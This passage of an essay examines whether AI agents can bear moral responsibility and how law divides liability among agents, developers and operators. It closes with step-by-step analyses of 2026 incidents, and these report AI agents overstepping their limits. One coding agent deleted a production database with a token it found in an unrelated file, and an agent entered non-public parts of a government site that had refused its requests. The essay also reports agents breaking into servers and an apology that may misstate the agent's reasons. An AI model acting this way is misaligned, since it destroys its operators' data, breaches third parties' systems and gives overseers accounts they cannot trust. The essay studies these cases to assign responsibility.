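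An agent's responsibility seems to depend on whether it has had a chance to question its values and change them. Carla has had no such chance on the first morning. If she is still stealing ten years later, after many conversations about it, her excuse is much weaker. A judge should therefore ask when the routing agent was last retrained and what it has been able to revise since. If somebody retrained it last week to care less about leaks, its position is close to Carla's on the first morning.

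### Goals that belong to the makers

Even if an agent can revise some of its values, its overall goal may still belong to someone else. According to Popa, Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that artificial systems are moral entities but not moral agents, because people design them and they perform their functions in a social setting. Popa also traces such systems' goals to their designers, but allows that the systems can set sub-goals.

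Popa discusses a Mars rover that learns new ways to explore and falls into a hole. The engineers didn't program the movement that led to the fall. But the fall defeats the purpose people gave the rover, so the engineers should consider such accidents when they design the next one, and Popa expects they would accept responsibility. In another example, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. The robot was pursuing its purpose of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that nobody had written into that purpose. Popa concludes that a judge should consider both the goals people set and the other norms a machine must respect.

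These examples give us good reason to question the engineers and the toymaker, but they don't show that the machine bears no responsibility. That would follow only if an agent weren't responsible for how it pursues somebody else's goal. But Ana, the employee who sent the clinic's records over path A, is responsible for choosing to ignore the leaks, even though the goal was the clinic's.

A defender of the objection can say that Ana could have resigned. Véliz similarly argues that if a chess program had real moral objections to playing chess and could act on them, it could at least shut itself down in protest. The ability to give up a goal seems more important than the goal's origin, since Ana's employer also gave her most of her goals at work.

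Language-model agents sometimes refuse tasks, but often because their developers trained them to refuse that kind of task. Investigators could give the routing agent harmful tasks that its developers had not anticipated and see whether it refuses, asks questions or carries on. If it pursues every goal it receives, however harmful, the objection is strong. If it gives up some goals for reasons it can apply to new cases, it has at least part of the independence it is said to lack.

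### Sampling and commitment

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the routing agent's model has written "send the records over path" and gives "A" a probability of 70% and "B" 30%. The agent would choose path B in about three runs out of ten.

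Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such a draw is not a choice and that language models are not fitting subjects of moral responsibility. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments that it can justify or disown.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
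3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the abilities in the second premise.

To explain the second premise, Keshet compares a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is just malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because they learn which tokens tend to follow which. In Keshet's view, models that also process images still rely too heavily on text. A reasoning model may write out several solutions and pick the most frequent one, but even then it doesn't recognise any of them as supported by better reasons.

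Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an agent the author of its actions, but it doesn't prevent authorship either. Engineers can remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable token. The routing agent would then take path A every time, but nobody would think it had become more committed to path A. It matters more whether the probabilities respond to reasons. If a leak warning reduces the probability of "A" from 70% to 10%, the warning has affected the decision even though the final choice is still random.

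Keshet also says that training teaches a model only to predict the next token, and that sampling comes later. This is incomplete for recent models, because developers also have them attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. What a model samples during training therefore affects how it later behaves.

The complaint about commitment is more serious. Keshet notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. This is a fair criticism of a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but some agents keep plans and notes over long tasks. Suppose the routing agent writes on Monday that it will not use any path with a leak rate above 1%. On Thursday a manager tells it to hurry. The agent reads its plan, refuses to use path A and explains why. On Friday it discovers that it broke the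 rule once on Tuesday, reports the breach and adds a check to prevent another.

According to Keshet, a person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise whether they kept it, and can acknowledge or disown the commitment. The routing agent does all of this, at least outwardly. To test whether the plan is more than an order the agent happens to find in its files, investigators could rerun Thursday's decision with Monday's rule, without it, and with a rule somebody else has planted, such as "always use the fastest path, whatever the risk". If the agent obeys any rule it finds, the plan is no more its own than the planted rule is. If it keeps Monday's rule in 45 of 50 runs but usually questions the planted rule for conflicting with the reasons in its notes, it is behaving much more like someone with a commitment.

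Memory and planning are therefore enough to answer the charge of inconsistency, but not the claim that nothing means anything to the agent. That claim goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. His argument applies to every computer program, whether or not it samples its outputs. Functionalists object that having a belief is just having a state that plays the right role. Keshet replies that the right organisation doesn't by itself make a state meaningful to the system. Functionalists deny this, so the reply will persuade only people who already agree with Searle.

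Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment requires a position in a practice rather than an ability. Participants in the practice assess one another, so others can challenge what they say and impose sanctions on them. When people talk to language models at present, only the people do the assessing, so on this account the models have no such position, however capable they are. Even a perfect memory would not give them one, and no test of their behaviour could show that they had it.

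Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the social position that commitment may require. An operator could record what its agents commit to do, demand reasons when they fail, and restrict what they may promise in future. It is debatable whether an agent would then bear the consequences or just run with different permissions. But if commitment depends on a social position, whether a program can be responsible depends partly on how people decide to treat it.

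### Whether humans are so different

In 2017 the legal theorist Jaap Hage defended a more general version of this idea. He argued that humans are more like programs than they suppose, so whatever justifies holding humans responsible could, in principle, justify holding a program responsible. The usual approach is to assume that humans are responsible and ask whether programs are enough like them.

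Hage starts from the claim that people attribute responsibility rather than discover it the way they might discover a pond in a forest. They can attribute it to organisations as well as to humans. Hage answers the objection that only humans have intentions and free will by arguing that, as far as science can tell, physical events have physical causes. The brain states that accompany an intention may move a person's arm, but there is no evidence that the conscious experience of intending does.

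Hage then considers whether people deserve blame because they could have acted differently. In his example, Claude causes a car accident while his children are quarrelling in the back seat. If we consider every fact about the situation, the accident was either inevitable or a matter of chance. If we consider Claude's driving skills but leave out the quarrel, he could have avoided it. But Hage argues that choosing which facts to leave out is already part of deciding whether to blame Claude, so Claude's ability to avoid the accident can't be an independent reason for blaming him.

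Holding someone responsible may also have good effects, such as changing how the agent behaves, influencing others and satisfying people who want wrongdoers to bear the consequences. A program could change its behaviour in this way if it took its possible liability into account while pursuing some wider aim. In 2017, Hage knew of no practical system that did this. He accepted that holding programmers or users liable might work better, and regarded this as a question for experiment.

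A serious objection to the argument about Claude is that his ability to drive safely while his children quarrel may be a fact about him, just as solubility is a fact about a sugar lump. A lump on a dry shelf is soluble, although it won't dissolve there. We ignore the shelf when we call the lump soluble, but ignoring it doesn't make the lump soluble. We could check Claude's ability by watching him on other journeys, and reruns provide the same kind of evidence about a software agent. If abilities are facts of this kind, people can sometimes deserve blame for failing to use them, and the same may be true of programs.

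Relying only on good effects also has a well-known problem, because punishing an innocent person might sometimes deter others. Hage's argument therefore suits liability, which the law sometimes imposes without fault, better than moral blame. But it gives sceptics a useful test, because a standard that requires an agent to have created its own values from nothing would also excuse every human.

### The comparison with corporations

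List made a related case in his 2021 paper by comparing AI systems with organisations. Companies are non-human agents that pursue goals, and people already hold them responsible. If a company can be responsible without a mind or feelings beyond those of its members, an AI system might be responsible without feelings too. The comparison also helps answer the objection about borrowed goals, since founders create companies for their own purposes.

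But as Semler notes, a company has conscious members. If a chemical company poisons a river, a director can read a letter from a sick child's father and feel ashamed. As far as anyone knows, nothing inside the routing agent can feel shame.

A defender of the comparison can reply that a company's decision may differ from what its members think. Suppose a company will sell a drug only if the drug is safe and affordable to make, and three directors vote on each question separately.

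| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the company sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can decide to sell a drug even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can have judgements that are not simply those of its members. If companies really are responsible, a responsible agent need not have feelings of its own. But conscious people cast all the company's votes, so the comparison doesn't show that there can be responsibility where nobody involved in the decision feels anything.

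The comparison with companies also bears on whether a program's states can mean anything. Gudmunsen reports that theorists of collective agency widely count a group's states as beliefs and intentions if they play the right role and others can interpret them that way. Many artificial agents already have states like these. A sceptic who accepts this standard for companies needs a reason to apply a stricter one to programs, and the obvious reason is that companies have conscious members.

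### Whom people blame

*¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (Letras Libres, 2023) cites 2021 work by Furlough and colleagues as evidence that people tend to attribute some responsibility to autonomous robots. It also notes that people sometimes punish animals without regarding them as morally responsible.

People's answers about a robot's responsibility can be hard to interpret. Someone who rates a delivery robot's responsibility for an accident as 4 out of 7 may mean that it caused the accident, that it has a fault or that it deserves resentment. Asking about each separately would be better. To learn whether people's blame depends on foresight and control, researchers could also tell only some participants that the robot had received a warning, or that it could have stopped.

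Even a very good experiment of this kind would show only how people assign blame. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and a survey at the time might have found that most people approved, but their approval would not have made the pigs guilty. Similarly, if nobody in a modern survey blamed a robot, that would not show the robot was innocent, because the participants might be wrong about what it could do.

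The findings still help predict how juries and customers will react, and they could help test Véliz's worry about people escaping blame. Researchers could describe the same accident to two groups and tell only one that the robot had chosen its own route. If that group demanded less compensation from the manufacturer, companies would have a financial reason to describe their products as autonomous.

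## Dividing responsibility between the agent and the people around it

When the clinic's records leak, the patients can blame the routing agent, the developer who built it, the network operator who deployed it, and the clinic that told it to hurry. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, sometimes none of the people around it is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

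Matthias starts from the two conditions that go back to Aristotle, control and knowledge. Traditionally, the maker of a machine decided what it would do, and the operator used it as the manual described, so one or the other could answer for the result. He thinks this stops working once machines learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control its behaviour and foresee it.
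2. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can no longer fully control or foresee what it will do.
3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

In this argument, "control" means people's control over the machine, and Matthias points out that some learning methods involve deliberately giving it up. In reinforcement learning, for example, a machine has to try actions to find out which ones work, so mistakes are part of the method. He concludes that people must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

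The second premise is true of particular actions but much less true of kinds of action. The developer of an email agent can't predict which message it will send to the wrong person. But in the test on email, calendar and ticket tasks, agents overstepped in about 15% of runs, and anyone who knows that figure can foresee that some messages will go to the wrong person. The developer also controlled whether the agent was released. Being unable to predict the particular mistake doesn't excuse the developer, just as being unable to predict whom a tiger will bite doesn't excuse a zookeeper who leaves its cage open.

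The argument is stronger where everyone took proper care. Suppose the developer tested the routing agent for months, the operator kept its records up to date and the clinic gave it a sensible instruction. Suppose also that the agent chose path A because of a quirk that no reasonable test would have found. In that case, nobody is a fitting target of blame unless the agent is.

### Meaningful human control

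In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent such gaps. They argued that designers should keep autonomous systems under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their account adapts Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, but applies it to people and machines together. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
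- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The routing agent fails the tracking condition if the operator's managers care about leaks but the agent chooses paths by speed alone. It fails the tracing condition if the manager who switched it on thought it was an ordinary timetable and nobody else understood it any better.

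Putting a person in the loop is not enough to meet these conditions. A clerk who has to approve 400 transfers an hour has nine seconds for each, which is too little time to weigh any of them. An agent that nobody watches can still be under meaningful human control if it handles leaks as its managers would want and one of them understands its limits.

Someone still has to decide whose reasons are relevant. If the managers care only about speed, an agent that ignores leaks is following their reasons, so the tracking condition protects patients only if their interests count as well. The two conditions are also more useful for designing a system than for judging a harm, because finding that nobody understood the agent doesn't show who should have understood it.

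### Whether there is a gap at all

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps do not exist. In their view, some harms are blameless, so it is appropriate that nobody is blamed for them. For other harms, people can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for what they did or failed to do beforehand. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, which arises when a machine's causal control over what it does falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate. The machine then poses a morally unacceptable risk.

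On this view, people should assess the routing agent before it does any harm. If it often sends records over paths prone to leaks when safer ones are readily available, it has a control gap, even if no record has leaked yet. If it almost never does so and a record leaks anyway, the leak may be nobody's fault. But somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the company that profits from the agent has a reason to set that level high.

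In 2021, Daniel Tigard also denied that the gap exists, because he thinks people have more ways of holding someone responsible than Matthias allowed for. They can demand an explanation, criticise conduct or insist on a correction, and they can direct some of these responses at machines. This answers part of the worry, since the operator can owe the patients an account of the leak even if it wasn't at fault. An account will not satisfy a patient who thinks somebody deserves blame.

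The responsibility gap therefore seems real but small. It covers only harms that an agent caused by choosing badly, when every person involved took due care and the agent itself doesn't qualify for blame. In most of the cases that people call gaps, nobody has yet examined what each person decided.

### A procedure for sharing it out

A judge can examine those decisions by applying the three conditions to each party. In this version of the leak, the routing agent relied on its two-year-old record and didn't open the security notice. Its developer had built in an automatic check for new notices but delivered the agent with the check switched off. The operator's manager knew about the check and left it off because it slowed transfers slightly. The clinic's receptionist asked for the fastest path inside the EU.

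The judge first lists everyone who contributed to the leak and what each decided. She then applies the conditions to each decision, using what that party knew or should have known at the time.

| Party and decision | Control | Foresight | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer delivered the agent with the check off | Could have left it on | Could foresee that records would go out of date | Could weigh the harm to patients |
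| Manager left the check off | Could have switched it on | Knew the record was two years old | Could weigh the harm to patients |
| Receptionist asked for the fastest path | Could have asked for a safe one | Had no access to leak rates | Could weigh the harm to patients |
| Agent took path A | Could have taken path B | Could have opened the notice | Counted a leak as a loss of 1,000 units |

The receptionist is excused because he couldn't have known about the leak rates. The agent, the manager and the developer each meet all the conditions for responsibility for their own decisions, but those decisions belong to different levels of action. At the operational level, only the agent chose to send the records over path A. At the tactical level, any of the three could have prevented the leak. At the strategic level, the agent fails the control condition for the policy, because it had no say in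 whether the check was on or whether a program should be routing medical records at all.

Small changes to the facts can shift responsibility. If the notice was on a staff page the agent couldn't open, the agent has an excuse and the manager's decision matters more. If the developer never mentioned the check in the manual, the manager has a partial excuse. If the operator warned the receptionist about path A and he insisted on it anyway, the receptionist loses his excuse.

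These verdicts are not shares of a fixed total, so dividing a sum of money requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value or a legal rule on damages.

### Why Sileno and Zurek hold only people liable

Sileno and Zurek would accept much of this division, since they allow machines the lower levels of responsibility and accountability but reserve liability for people. They separate determining an action from justifying it, so the routing agent could choose the path while another program, or an engineer, explains the choice. Several parties can also share the explaining when each knows only part of what happened.

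In their comparison with the dog trained to attack trespassers, the owner keeps all the liability. They add that whether owners may train aggressive dogs is a social question for policy, not dog trainers, to settle. Giving up training altogether would be a poor solution, since blind people need guide dogs.

The dog analogy works well for an agent with one owner who trained it for a dangerous job. It is less helpful for the routing agent, which one company trained and another deployed, because "the owner is fully liable" doesn't settle how the two companies should divide liability. Sileno and Zurek also hold the dog's owner liable, both morally and legally, when a technical failure left the gate open. Making her pay is easy to defend because she chose to keep a dangerous dog, but blaming her for the open gate is harder if she had it inspected the day before. She can fairly be blamed for the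 dog's training, which is a decision about policy.

### A processor that has to judge its instructions

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the operator's ability to excuse itself by saying that it only did what the clinic asked. The regulation distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data for the controller. If the operator processes the records on the clinic's behalf, the clinic is the controller and the operator is the processor.

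A processor may generally act only on the controller's documented instructions, but if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, Article 28 requires it to tell the controller immediately. This duty is somewhat weaker than the one Sileno and colleagues find in the article. The processor must form an opinion and report any breach it sees, but it doesn't have to guarantee that the controller is right about everything. Article 32 also requires the processor itself to keep the data secure in proportion to the risk.

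If the operator knows that path A leaks, it therefore can't choose a path on speed alone and should ask the clinic before sending the records. Under Article 82, it may have to compensate patients if it breaches the duties the regulation places on processors or disregards the clinic's lawful instructions. If it uses the records for its own purposes, such as training its routing software, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28.

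The operator can build the duty to speak up into its software agent by having it stop and ask when an instruction looks unlawful. If the agent fails to ask, the fault may lie in its foresight or its values, but the operator, not the agent, has breached the regulation.

### Sheltering the makers and sacrificing the operator

Véliz worries that blaming algorithms would let their makers escape blame. The sharing procedure reduces this risk because it gives the developer's decision its own row, whatever the judge concludes about the agent. But companies can shift the burden to customers without a theory of machine responsibility. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the largest AI developers updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers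 to bear the losses their AI agent causes.

Blame can also fall on a human operator who has little power over an automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018 an Uber test car running the company's own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. The Board also found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it criticised Uber's weak safety practices and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided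 not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have watched the road, and the three conditions give her some responsibility for not doing so. But Uber decided to have one person in the car instead of two, and people who monitor a reliable machine for hours are known to stop paying attention. A judge who looks only at the last person able to prevent a harm will miss decisions like this. The clerk with nine seconds for each approval is in a worse position than Vasquez, because he could not judge a transfer properly even with his full attention, so his signature should give him very little responsibility.

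### Foreseeability in negligence

Courts have mostly dealt with software by asking what companies and people did. At a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion on 13 October 2026, Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told companies that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). He also thought the commission could apply its ban on unfair or deceptive business practices to companies that use AI.

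According to Keith, someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury the law recognises. Foreseeability matters to most of these steps, because courts don't expect people to guard against dangers that no reasonable person would have thought of.

A defendant usually needs to foresee only the kind of harm, much as Fischer and Tognazzini argued about Jeff. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The House of Lords found the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent wipes a hospital's files in some bizarre way can still be negligent if the loss of files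 was foreseeable.

In 2025 the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor applied a systems theory of accidents to these questions. They looked for fault among all the parties that build, supply and use an AI system, and considered what each could foresee and what care it could reasonably take. This approach suits the routing case better than a search for one cause. The agent's choice of path A may have surprised the developer, but an old record and a disabled check are common hazards that ordinary precautions can deal with. The check would have taken about 0.1 units of time and saved an expected 14, so leaving it off looks like a failure of reasonable care.

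Negligence is hard to apply to harms of a new kind and to products that many people have modified. Panellists at the October discussion mentioned open-source models that several parties had changed in turn. The patient also has to find out what each company knew, which is difficult when the companies hold the logs.

### Intent in criminal law

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake is not a thief. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likewise prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Suppose a company gives an agent an innocent task, and the agent breaks into another firm's server because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Dickinson Wright points out that the agent did not intend anything in the way the law usually understands intent, and that the company may not have known what the agent was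 doing.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent arguably did intend the break-in if it would not have issued the commands unless they could open the server. But a court can't simply transfer that intention to the company. Participants in the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had a criminal purpose because its agent did something unlawful. They also noted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness, which roughly means consciously taking an unjustified risk. This is easier to prove against a company that kept an agent running after learning that it broke into servers.

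Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes another solution, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026. The decree makes it a crime to leave out mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody wanted the system to do what it did, because the omission is itself the offence. In suits for damages, the decree has the court presume causation unless the defendant disproves it.

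### California's bar on one defence

In California, defendants can no longer use the simplest form of Matthias's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill, AB 316, in 2025 (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

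The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was more at fault. In a Californian court, the operator in the routing case couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the leak or that the developer should have left the check on.

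The section therefore removes the part of Matthias's argument about autonomy and leaves the part about foresight. This division is sensible because whether a program acted without supervision shows little about what its owner should have expected, and owners often choose a program because it needs no supervision.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by imposing liability without fault for some harms. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

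A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer who can still update an agent therefore can't escape liability by showing that the agent became defective after the sale.

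The rules also help claimants when only the companies hold the evidence. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

Under one defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so Matthias's argument could still apply in some cases. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states can depart from this defence under strict conditions.

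The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Suppose Marta buys an agent to tidy her home computer, and a defect makes it destroy her family photographs. If recovering them costs €4,000, she can claim that sum from the manufacturer. If the defect was in a component from another company, she may be able to claim the whole sum from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to her. But if the agent sends €4,000 of her savings to the wrong account, she can't claim it under the directive, which, as ActuIA points out, doesn't cover lost money.

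The clinic's patients would also get little from the directive. A leak does not destroy or corrupt their records, and the clinic uses those records professionally in any case. A patient who developed a recognised psychological illness because of the leak might have a claim. The others would have to rely on negligence or on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

A directive also works mainly through national laws, and some countries were late in passing them. In October 2026, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Matheson found on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft law. The United Kingdom is further behind, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).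 The UK's Law Commission proposed similar rules on 8 October 2026 and is consulting on them until 14 January 2027.

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split by late October over bringing such rules back.

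### Bills in the US Congress

No US federal statute specifically covers liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, after agents had broken into outside systems, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

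The test for developers resembles the foreseeability condition, since "had reason to know" covers what they should have foreseen. Read literally, the test for operators requires the agent to be reckless, so a court would have to decide whether a program can consciously take an unjustified risk. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because it concerns a person's state of mind.

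*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. Neither bill had become law when Dickinson Wright reviewed their status on 9 November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain, because the Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, so it gives an injured person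 no legal basis to sue.

In the meantime, American courts apply general law. Dickinson Wright cites a leading summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is somebody who acts for another and owes them duties. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes, but a company can't use this defense for its software if the law treats the software as its tool.

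### Whether the agent itself can be liable

No legal system appears to make a software agent liable as of December 2026. The EU's directive and California's section both direct claims at people and organisations. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline to what the chatbot had told him.

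In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The idea never became law. Utah, by contrast, prohibited its public bodies in 2024 from recognising AI as a legal person.

A group at Harvard has proposed a limited exception, which Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain borrow from medieval English law about animals. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether somebody can answer for them:

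| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents |

Owners remain liable for their agents, whether low-risk ("Pomeranians") or high-risk ("pit bulls"). People mostly tolerate ownerless, low-risk agents ("foxes"), although a creator who deliberately shares a malicious model could be liable. The group wants regulators to keep ownerless, high-risk agents ("wolves") away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that record who owns an agent and what it may do.

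The Harvard proposal also covers agents that investigators can't trace to any person, a case that Sileno and Zurek leave out. Weinstock suggests giving these agents legal liability like that of a corporation. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to making the agent liable, but it doesn't depend on the agent being responsible. A company can owe damages without anyone settling whether it has beliefs, and the same could be true of a program.

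The comparison has a practical weakness. A company normally has assets that a court can seize, but an untraceable agent may have none, or may hold them beyond any court's reach, in which case a judgment against it would pay the victims nothing. Limited liability could also tempt people to cut their visible ties to a dangerous agent. Weinstock proposes industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds, which would work much like Snapper's malpractice insurance of 1985. The October panel considered mandatory insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear power. Its experts warned that insurers would struggle to price it, because the technology changes quickly and a single weakness could affect many companies' systems at once.

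## Two incidents of 2026 judged step by step

The routing agent's case is invented, so investigators could rerun it as often as they liked. Anyone judging a real incident must rely mostly on what companies and governments choose to publish. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a small company's database, apparently without realising what the database contained. In June an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that had refused its requests. Nobody had asked either agent to do this, but the OpenAI agent seems to have foreseen much more of what it was doing.

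### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the live database that customers use, along with its backups.

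On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway had done so by Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The harm was therefore about two days of disruption rather than the permanent loss Crane feared.

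**Causal contribution.** The agent's command deleted the volume. This finding is very secure because Crane and Railway both published the command, and only a request log showing that somebody else sent it would overturn the finding. Other causes also contributed. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explains that the token gave access to everything in the account and that a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo one. A narrower token or the same 48-hour delay would probably have prevented the disruption. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the agent's command, PocketOS's storage of the token and Railway's design of the interface each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

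**Control.** The agent probably controlled what it did, because it could have stopped to ask a question, and Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody told it to delete a database. This is only moderately certain, because nobody has published reruns that show whether its choice responds to reasons. Investigators could recreate the staging job and add a note that the volume also holds customers' bookings. If the agent still deleted the volume in nearly every run, a judge would have to doubt either its control or its values. Investigators could also check the original session log for an instruction to finish the job without asking questions, which would have removed one of the agent's options.

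**Foreseeability.** The only published evidence of what the agent foresaw is an explanation it wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This may be true, but it is weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons often differ from what produced its choice. The agent also claimed to have violated every principle it had been given. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. That rule did not strictly apply, because deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the agent may just have been writing what apologies usually contain.

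A judge can decide whether the loss was foreseeable without relying on the confession. According to Crane, Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the agent could presumably have read this. Checking would also have taken very little time. Suppose a question would have delayed the job by 10 minutes, and PocketOS and its customers lost 200 hours of work. Asking was then worthwhile if the chance of deleting live data exceeded 10 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.08%. Railway's own dashboard worked differently, which partly excuses the agent for not expecting the deletion to be immediate, but not for failing to check what the volume contained.

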